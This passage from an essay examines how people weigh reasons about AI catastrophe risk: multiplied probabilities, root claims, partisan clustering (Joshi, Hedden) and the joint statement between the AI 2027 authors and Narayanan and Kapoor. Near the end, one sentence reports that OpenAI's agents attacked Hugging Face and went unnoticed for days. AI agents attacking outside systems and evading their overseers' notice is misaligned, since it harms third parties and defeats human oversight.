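0.50 × 0.82 × 0.89 ≈ 36.5%

With six such steps, the careless method gives 1.6% and the correct one 27%.

Yudkowsky's example was Nate Silver's forecast of "six stages of doom" for Donald Trump's first campaign for the Republican nomination. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had judged the later primaries without imagining how he would rate Trump after a string of victories. He also criticised Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later) would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional, that he saw only one serious route to revival and that he had wanted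 cryonics to work. He added that businesses successfully use the method to predict how many people will complete a series of steps, such as those leading to a purchase. But a business can measure how many people who finish one step go on to the next, so it doesn't have to imagine the earlier steps having happened, and nobody has such figures for AI catastrophes.

Soares suspected that Carlsmith's 5% came mostly from his method of multiplying the probabilities of six steps. If people try to look reasonably uncertain by giving each step about 50%, six steps will produce about 1.6% and three steps 12.5%, whatever the subject. Carlsmith had also tried a version with three steps, and his probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20% multiply to 4.6%, so using fewer steps didn't raise his answer as Soares's theory predicts. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because Carlsmith had tried to keep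 his answers consistent and admitted that he was used to thinking in six steps. Soares's own estimate was 77% with three steps and 69% with six, and he took the difference as a sign that he hadn't fully escaped the fallacy.

Carlsmith answered that some predictions do require many separate things to happen. If somebody predicts that a man will win the lottery and that lightning will soon strike him while a shark is eating him, it is right to multiply the probabilities. A good argument should have one step for each separate thing that must happen, and if something links the steps, that link should be its own step.

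An author also chooses which outcome to describe as a chain of conditions. Soares wrote an example in which humanity survives only if it has at least twenty years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy, and researchers approach it seriously and competently. Someone might assign these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. But if they also accepted Carlsmith's 5% chance of catastrophe, their probabilities for the two outcomes would add up to only 27.5%. Carlsmith replied that survival probably doesn't require all three conditions. If people had a 30% chance of surviving when at least one condition failed, the total chance of survival would be about 46%. Someone who has written a chain for one outcome should therefore write one for the opposite outcome too, and check that the two probabilities add up to 100%.

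Lists of alternative routes can mislead in the other direction. In the forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, the pseudonymous TFD points out that someone who slightly overestimates the probability of each of many routes will greatly overestimate the total. If ten independent routes each have a 2% chance, the total risk is 18%, but someone who gives each route 10% because they are reluctant to go lower will get 65%. TFD says people rarely do this calculation and instead just call the case "disjunctive", leaving listeners to suppose the total is high.

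### One consideration that outweighs the rest

A single consideration can be large enough to decide a question. Adam Gleave, another of the researchers AI Impacts interviewed, found the traditional arguments for AI risk unconvincing. He thought there was about a 10% chance that alignment was as hard as a caricature of MIRI's view suggests. He supported safety work anyway, because some organisations were trying very hard to build AGI and would transform the world if they succeeded. According to Shah's summary, that alone was enough to justify some effort.

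The probability of a consideration can determine whether it outweighs the others. A 20% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 1.6 billion expected deaths, more than almost any delay in medical research could cause. A 0.1% chance amounts to 8 million, and a long delay to an important cure could cause more deaths than that. A pessimist may therefore conclude from the stakes alone that the risk outweighs other considerations, but an optimist may not be able to, unless they also count all the future people who would never be born.

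Under this defence, the other considerations can be true and still be too unimportant to change the conclusion. Suppose one consideration has a weight of 100 in favour of a policy and nine others have a weight of 3 each. Even if all nine count against the policy, the total is still 73 in favour. A person in this position can accept all nine and keep her conclusion, so if she denies them, the weight of her main consideration doesn't explain why.

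Shah made concessions of this kind. The economist Robin Hanson had told AI Impacts that advanced AI was probably centuries away and that most safety work would be wasted until researchers had a concrete design to study. He also said that thousands of enthusiasts predicting doom would teach people to ignore warnings, though he thought it worth having perhaps a hundred people work on the problem. Shah wrote that he agreed with almost all of this, although it was close to an argument against his own job.

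### Causes of a catastrophe and costs of a policy

Whether a catastrophe will happen is a question of fact, but a future catastrophe, unlike natural selection, hasn't yet had effects that could serve as evidence. People can only study its possible causes, as historians study the causes of the rise of farming. Causes can push in opposite directions even when the outcome is almost certain. For example, a town may be almost certain to flood after a record snowfall even though the soil is dry and the reservoir upstream is half empty.

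When Carlsmith discusses whether AI systems will do a trillion dollars of damage, he lists factors on both sides. Companies have strong reasons to avoid such an expensive mistake, and he expects smaller accidents to give them some warning. But some developers will be less careful than others, and he is pessimistic about international cooperation. A reader could raise his 65% estimate to 99% and still accept that companies want to avoid disasters, if she thinks this motive is too weak to prevent them.

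Carlsmith and Soares also disagreed about how the world responds to warnings. Soares argued that Covid had been a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics, yet he didn't expect governments to end research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found this fairly compelling but pointed to the world's reaction to the much smaller disasters at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. Both examples can be good evidence, and even someone who is sure of the outcome has no reason to dismiss either.

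Policies have drawbacks whatever the level of risk. A pause in AI development would delay some medicines even if the chance of catastrophe were 99%. If the chance were zero, a subsidy for AI companies would still use money the state could have spent on something else. A person can therefore be justified in being nearly certain about AI risk, and right about the best policy, but wrong to say that the policy has no drawbacks.

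### Removing the root claim

A person who thinks that her views depend on one claim can test this by stating the claim in a sentence and supposing that it is false. She writes down which of her other beliefs should change and in which direction, then asks herself what she would actually believe. A critic can ask her the same questions.

Shah did something similar in his interview. He thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would not cause an existential catastrophe even without extra effort from people focused on the long-term future, largely because he expected AI to improve gradually. Supposing instead that its abilities would jump suddenly, he put the chance of doom at 70%, though he was very unsure of that figure. He said a jump would weaken three of his reasons for optimism: that people would see problems coming, that they would understand AI systems better over time, and that rivals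 would have little to gain by racing. He did not list his doubts about whether the classic arguments describe real AI systems. His two figures are consistent only if he gave a sudden jump at most about a 14% chance.

The test is most informative when the beliefs should change in different ways. Suppose a pessimist believes that alignment is extremely hard and holds three other beliefs, but alignment turns out to be easy.

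| Belief | What should happen to it |
|---|---|
| Companies will release AI systems that seek power | It becomes much less likely |
| Powerful AI will arrive within ten years | It stays about the same |
| Governments will fail to agree on a halt | It becomes somewhat more likely |

The harder someone thinks alignment is, the more likely they should consider the release of dangerous systems, because companies are more likely to release systems that seek power if safe ones are difficult to build.

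When AGI arrives has little to do with how hard alignment is. Carlsmith called the two "pretty uncorrelated" in his reply to Soares. The date does affect whether people solve the problem in time, and Soares would give humanity much better odds if AGI came after 2070. But having less time doesn't make the problem itself harder, and evidence about its difficulty is no reason to change a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

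Evidence that alignment is hard should make a failure to agree on a halt less likely. Christiano argued that even a proof that alignment was impossible could help, because nobody wants to build a system that will turn on its makers, so people would be more likely to agree not to build one. The effect depends on whether governments believe the proof. According to Shah, MIRI thinks the case for danger is already compelling, so it is more pessimistic about people responding to further arguments. Even so, better evidence that alignment is hard shouldn't make an agreement less likely.

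If a pessimist supposes that alignment is easy and becomes more optimistic about all three beliefs, her original claim wasn't what connected them. An optimist who thinks alignment is easy can suppose that it is hard. She should then expect more dangerous releases, leave her forecast of when powerful AI will arrive unchanged, and think a halt more likely. If she instead makes that forecast fifty years later, she may be protecting her optimism.

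The direction of each change is more informative than its size. Yudkowsky and Carlsmith both warn that people struggle to imagine learning something surprising, and so change their other beliefs too little. A small change in the right direction is therefore a weak sign of bias, while a change in an unrelated belief needs an explanation.

One respectable explanation, which Carlsmith mentions, is that a person holds both beliefs because she thinks Yudkowsky is right about AI in general. If he turned out to be wrong about alignment, she would have a reason to doubt his arrival date too. Someone else could trust Narayanan and Kapoor in the same way. In either case, the claim to test is that the chosen expert is reliable, and each mistake the expert makes should somewhat lower the person's confidence in all the beliefs she took from him.

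## How to check one's own list of reasons

How much a unanimous list should raise a person's confidence depends on how often she would have produced one anyway. Suppose a voter starts at even odds on whether a policy is good and asks two advisers to go through its ten main effects. One adviser is a loyal supporter. He reports ten favourable effects out of ten with probability 0.9 when a policy is good and 0.8 when it is bad. The other adviser is choosier, and her probabilities are 0.18 and 0.02. After a unanimous report, the probability that the policy is good is

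loyal adviser: 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53%

choosy adviser: 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.02) = 90%

The two advisers could give identical reports. But if the loyal adviser admits a drawback, the probability falls from 50% to 33%, because he so rarely admits one. The same admission from the choosy adviser lowers it only to 46%.

Someone checking her own list doesn't know which adviser she resembles. If she starts out thinking the two equally likely, a unanimous list should make her 89% sure she resembles the loyal one, because loyal advisers produce such lists much more often. The list should therefore raise her confidence in her position to only 57%, which is much closer to the 53% that a loyal adviser's list would justify than to the 90% that the other adviser's would.

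These figures are based on the tally alone. She can also examine the reasons themselves, and if one is clearly sound and very weighty, it hardly matters how she arrived at the other nine. The tally matters more when the reasons are hard to check, as forecasts about AI usually are.

### Joshi's argument about partisans

The philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi applies a similar doubt to whole political camps in *What are the chances you're right about everything?* (2020). He lists nine American disputes, including abortion, carbon taxes, gun control, the minimum wage and police treatment of African Americans. An opinion on one doesn't commit anyone to an opinion on another. Yet in a 2018 survey of 406 people by Simon Cullen, a single left-right factor accounted for 44% of the variation in the answers. Opinions on the minimum wage and the police had a correlation of 0.44, compared with correlations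 of about 0.3 in Field's survey of AI experts.

If one party's supporters are right about all nine issues, the other party's supporters are wrong about all nine, and Joshi thinks ignorance can't explain that. Someone who guesses on a physics exam with two options per question gets about half of them right. To get them all wrong, she would need a method that reliably finds the false answer, which Joshi calls being "anti-reliable". Physicists' answers to such an exam would form one cluster around the truth and other people's would scatter, whereas American political opinions form two clusters. Joshi finds it more plausible that neither side is right about everything, and that people on both sides get many of their opinions from their friends and the news they choose.

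He allows that a single mistake can have many effects. An engineer who thinks the Moon's gravity is 2.62 metres per second squared, when it is 1.62, will get every landing calculation wrong. Libertarians and Marxists may likewise derive their opinions from one principle, and if so, this particular challenge doesn't apply to them. But if nine disputes rest on five separate principles, a partisan still has to explain why her opponents are wrong about all five.

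Joshi also considers whether psychology could explain such consistent error. Lower intelligence wouldn't explain it, because it would produce scattered mistakes. Some psychologists think conservatives react more strongly to threats, but whether that is a fault depends on how dangerous the world is. Similarly, AI optimists can't dismiss pessimists as anxious without first settling how dangerous AI is, and the same applies to pessimists who dismiss optimists as complacent. Joshi's most promising candidate is Jonathan Haidt's theory that conservatives respond to loyalty, authority and sanctity as well as to care and fairness. A liberal could say that the first three mislead people, and a conservative could say that liberals overlook them, but either would need an independent argument about which responses track the truth.

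According to Joshi, the pressure to moderate grows with the number of unrelated issues and with how tightly opinions on them cluster. It is therefore weaker for most AI experts, whose opinions are only loosely correlated, than for the few people who hold a complete package with great confidence.

### Replies to Joshi

One of Brian Hedden's two main objections in *The Rational Partisan* is that people who are wrong about every disputed issue could still be right about most issues. Liberals and conservatives agree about a vast number of things, such as that slavery should be illegal and that the United States shouldn't launch a nuclear attack on Britain. This defeats the idea that one side must be reliably wrong in general, though Joshi usually limited his claim to disputed issues. But it doesn't make it likely that one side is right about every dispute. If each side is equally likely to be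 right about each of nine unrelated disputes, the chance that one side or the other is right about all nine is 1 in 256.

Hedden's other objection uses a model in which people answer unrelated yes-or-no questions. Some think for themselves, and each has a better than even chance of getting any question right. The rest pick an opinion leader at random and copy all of that leader's answers. If there are ten questions and the chance of a right answer is 0.6, an independent thinker gets all ten right with probability 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Any particular list with one mistake is less likely, at 0.4%. In a large population, the independent thinkers will therefore form a cluster around the truth, while each leader's followers form a cluster somewhere else. Anyone who is right about everything is almost certainly in a cluster, so a person who learns that she is in one should become more confident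 that she is right about everything. Hedden puts the new probability at around 50% for someone at the centre of one of two clusters.

Hedden is right that the probability rises, but the size of the increase depends on how many people belong to clusters. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is 0.6% divided by the share of the population at the centre of some cluster. If half the population are followers, the new probability is about 1.2%. To reach 50%, only about 1.2% of people could be at the centre of any cluster. Hedden's figure treats the two clusters as equally likely to be the one a person belongs to, but a cluster of followers could easily be a hundred times as large as the one around the truth.

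Hedden's model also supports much of Joshi's advice. When two clusters disagree about a question and a person has no evidence about which cluster is the truthful one, Hedden says her confidence in her answer should fall to around 50%. It can be higher if she has evidence about the question itself, such as studies of what a minimum wage does to employment. He is right about this, because the existence of a rival camp is no reason to ignore good evidence. He also suggests that she could ask herself whether she copied a leader, but this is less reliable. Joshi cites a 2003 study by Geoffrey Cohen in which people's attitudes to a policy depended almost entirely on their party's stated position, although they denied that their party had influenced them.

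*How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information* (2024) offers a different defence, arguing that partisans trust their own side because they infer that its members are more likely to be right. Joshi already accepts deferring to a reliable group if its members have good reason to think it reliable. The inference may explain how sincere people end up in clusters, but members of both clusters can make it. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Ignore Unwelcome Epistemic Company*, which is about whether agreeing with disreputable people is a reason for doubt, lends Joshi some support by calling unreliable people common and anti-reliable people "incredibly rare".

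Joshi would rather people became less confident and looked for the evidence their opponents have seen than switched a few opinions to the other side. He imagines Bill, who forms his opinions by reading tea leaves and ends up with four conservative and five liberal ones. Bill escapes the challenge, but that doesn't make his opinions any better.

### Ways to check a list

A person can judge each consideration separately before deciding what they add up to. Starting with a conclusion is risky because, as Greenwald (1986) puts it, "preliminary hypotheses have a decided advantage" when people judge. The students in the libel experiment misremembered their first ratings, so it helps to write them down. But those students had also rated the points separately at the start, and their opinions shifted anyway. A written record can therefore reveal a shift but may not prevent one. The experiment also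 didn't test whether people who rate points separately reach better verdicts. A group could go further by having a different member answer each question without hearing the others' answers.

Most people who argue about AI have already reached a conclusion, so they need a check that works afterwards. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested one. Lord and colleagues thought that biases like those in the 1979 capital punishment experiment arise because people fail to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. In two experiments with 150 participants in total, people judged evidence on social issues or tested their first impressions of someone's personality. The researchers prompted some of them to consider the opposite, either by telling them to or by giving them materials that made the opposite possibility more obvious. People judging a study,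 for instance, had to ask whether they would have rated it the same way if it had produced the opposite result. In both experiments, this reduced bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

The instruction to be fair may have done less because people already thought they were being fair, while the question about the opposite result gave them something specific to do. But these were short tasks with an experimenter present, and they don't show that people remember to ask the question without being prompted.

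Asking how one would have graded a study had it found the opposite is useful even to someone who reasons perfectly. The woman in the earlier example, who believed that execution deters murder, gave the study that agreed with her a 62% chance of being sound. She would have given it 29% had it found no deterrence, so the other 33 points come from her existing belief.

Someone who thinks AI will change society slowly may dismiss high scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of what AI systems can do, because the tests are unlike real work. He should ask whether he would have welcomed low scores as a sign of slow progress. Someone who expects rapid change should ask whether she would have explained low scores away.

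It also helps to name the strongest counterconsideration and say how far it moves one's estimate. Unlike removing a root claim, which means supposing that a belief is false, this check starts from something the person accepts as true. For example, a pessimist who puts the chance of catastrophe at 67% might say that present models behave better than she expected, and that she would otherwise be at 80%. She is treating their good behaviour as halving the odds of catastrophe, from 4:1 to 2:1. If she would otherwise be at 68%, she is giving it almost no weight. Smaller counterconsiderations matter too, since five independent ones that each cut the odds by a fifth would take her from 80% to 57%.

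The number matters because people can state an opposing argument well without changing their minds, as many participants in the forecasters' adversarial collaboration did. Someone who gives a number tells others what would follow if the counterconsideration turned out stronger or weaker than she thought.

### The anti-debate

In April 2026 the podcaster Liv Boeree released what she called an "anti-debate" between Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Dean Ball, the lead writer of the White House's AI Action Plan. She asked them whether governments should regulate advanced AI or leave it to the market and the heads of technology companies. They first debated in the usual way. Then each had to make the best case for the other's view and attack his own arguments, and together they looked for a synthesis or new solutions (Boeree 2026, *Anti-Debate*).

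Neither Ball nor Kokotajlo fits a simple package of views. In his introduction to a December 2025 interview with Ball, Wiblin reports that Ball puts the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80–90% but thinks most proposals for governing AI are premature. Ball had earlier appeared with Kokotajlo in The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, after Kokotajlo left OpenAI because he had lost hope that it would handle AGI responsibly. Ball has since joined OpenAI to build a team working on its AI policy, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

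Boeree's announcement doesn't list what either man conceded. She asked viewers whom they found more compelling, but to find out whether the format makes people less one-sided, she would need each speaker's estimates on several questions before and after. Concessions in such a format are also hard to interpret, because when the rules require a speaker to attack his own case, a stubborn speaker will do it as readily as an open-minded one. Viewers would learn more if a speaker later repeated a concession unprompted.

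### The joint statement

Kokotajlo had already taken part in a more detailed exercise. In July 2025, participants in a workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future of AI and were surprised that they couldn't find any. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then drafted a statement from conversations with people on both sides, who rewrote it until they were satisfied. The resulting paper, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), appeared in Asterisk's newsletter that November and lists eleven points of agreement.

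Much of it depends on what they call "strong AGI", AI that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and more cheaply. The table lists the points that are hardest to reconcile with each side's general view.

| Subject | Authors of *AI 2027* | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029 | If it arrives within ten years, their "normal technology" view has failed or is no longer useful |
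| Ability | At the end of 2029, AI may still be unable to book a flight reliably | By 2027 or 2028, AI may outscore experts on most existing benchmarks |
| Effects on society | Until strong AGI arrives, AI will spread gradually and work mostly as a tool | In the long run, AI could automate most mental work |
| Safety | Wider use of AI is generally good, and can help defenders | Alignment is unsolved, and tests often miss the failures |

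Some of these points are easy to agree to. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect strong AGI within ten years, so they can easily accept that it would be abnormal, which is true almost by definition. The *AI 2027* team agreed "only barely" that strong AGI probably won't arrive before 2029. Kokotajlo's median date was 2030, Thomas Larsen's was 2033, and Eli Lifland's was 2035. All three had pushed their dates back by two to four years since April.

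Narayanan and Kapoor conceded more on safety. Their April 2025 essay made no clear concession to the pessimists on the ten questions compared earlier. By November they agreed that AI systems will continue to be misaligned on the current trajectory, that people should treat every system as possibly misaligned, and that rapid improvement in secret could be catastrophic. They may have believed all this in April and left it out of the essay.

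Both sides supported independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government, and opposed giving current AI systems control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They could agree because these measures make sense whether change is fast or slow. They still disagreed about whether society could control very capable AI without solving alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor thought other safeguards would help, while *AI 2027* expected them to fail as AI became increasingly superhuman.

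In Hedden's model, an answer that separate clusters share is almost certainly right. The two sides here weren't separate in his sense, since they had studied the same AI systems and were looking for statements they could all sign. They agreed, for instance, that AI before strong AGI wouldn't be able to operate autonomously for long periods. Eight months later OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI took several days to notice. People can dispute how long a "long period" is, but the incident is at least some evidence against that claim.

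A reader asked what evidence in the next two or three years would most change each side's mind. Kapoor and colleagues said they were working on measurements that could distinguish the two futures early. These would be a better check than the list of agreements, because each side would have to say in advance how a bad result would change its forecast.

### Token concessions and false balance

If people get credit for conceding things, they will concede whatever matters least to their position. An optimist can say that AI has risks, or a pessimist that it has benefits, without changing anything else they claim. This is a good objection to counting concessions, but a weaker one to asking how far each concession moves an estimate, because a token concession then shows up as a very small number. People can still make up the number, so a critic would have to compare it with what they later say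 and do.

These checks can create false balance, pushing people towards the middle when the evidence is lopsided, if they set a quota for counterconsiderations. Suppose a woman is 99% sure of something, and her strongest counterconsideration divides the odds by 1.2. She should report 98.8%, so being honest about it barely changes her estimate. If somebody insists that she find three counterconsiderations and let each one halve the odds, she ends up at 92.5%, and her stated chance of being wrong rises more than sevenfold for no good reason. The check should let her report that she looked hard and found very little.

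Answering every objection carries a similar risk, because a long series of replies can make a settled question look open. Neil Levy's *Social Epistemic Warrant?* responds to Joshi's argument that experts and the public lose their warrant for a claim unless the experts are seen to address even poor objections. Naming the strongest consideration against one's view is much less demanding than answering every objection.

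Checking can also put a camp at a disadvantage if the other camp doesn't do it. Suppose a pessimist honestly checks her reasons and lowers her estimate from 60% to 40%, while an optimist refuses to check his and stays at 1%. An onlooker who averages the two will move toward the optimist, from about 30% to about 20%. Joshi discusses this kind of imbalance in *Zetetic Intransigence and Democratic Participation*. He thinks people can moderate their beliefs in response to disagreement without giving up fairness in a democracy, but he sees no such solution when opponents won't moderate how they look for evidence. An advocate might therefore have a reason to keep her doubts out of a public debate, but that is no reason to skip the check in private, where a mistaken estimate would mislead her own decisions.
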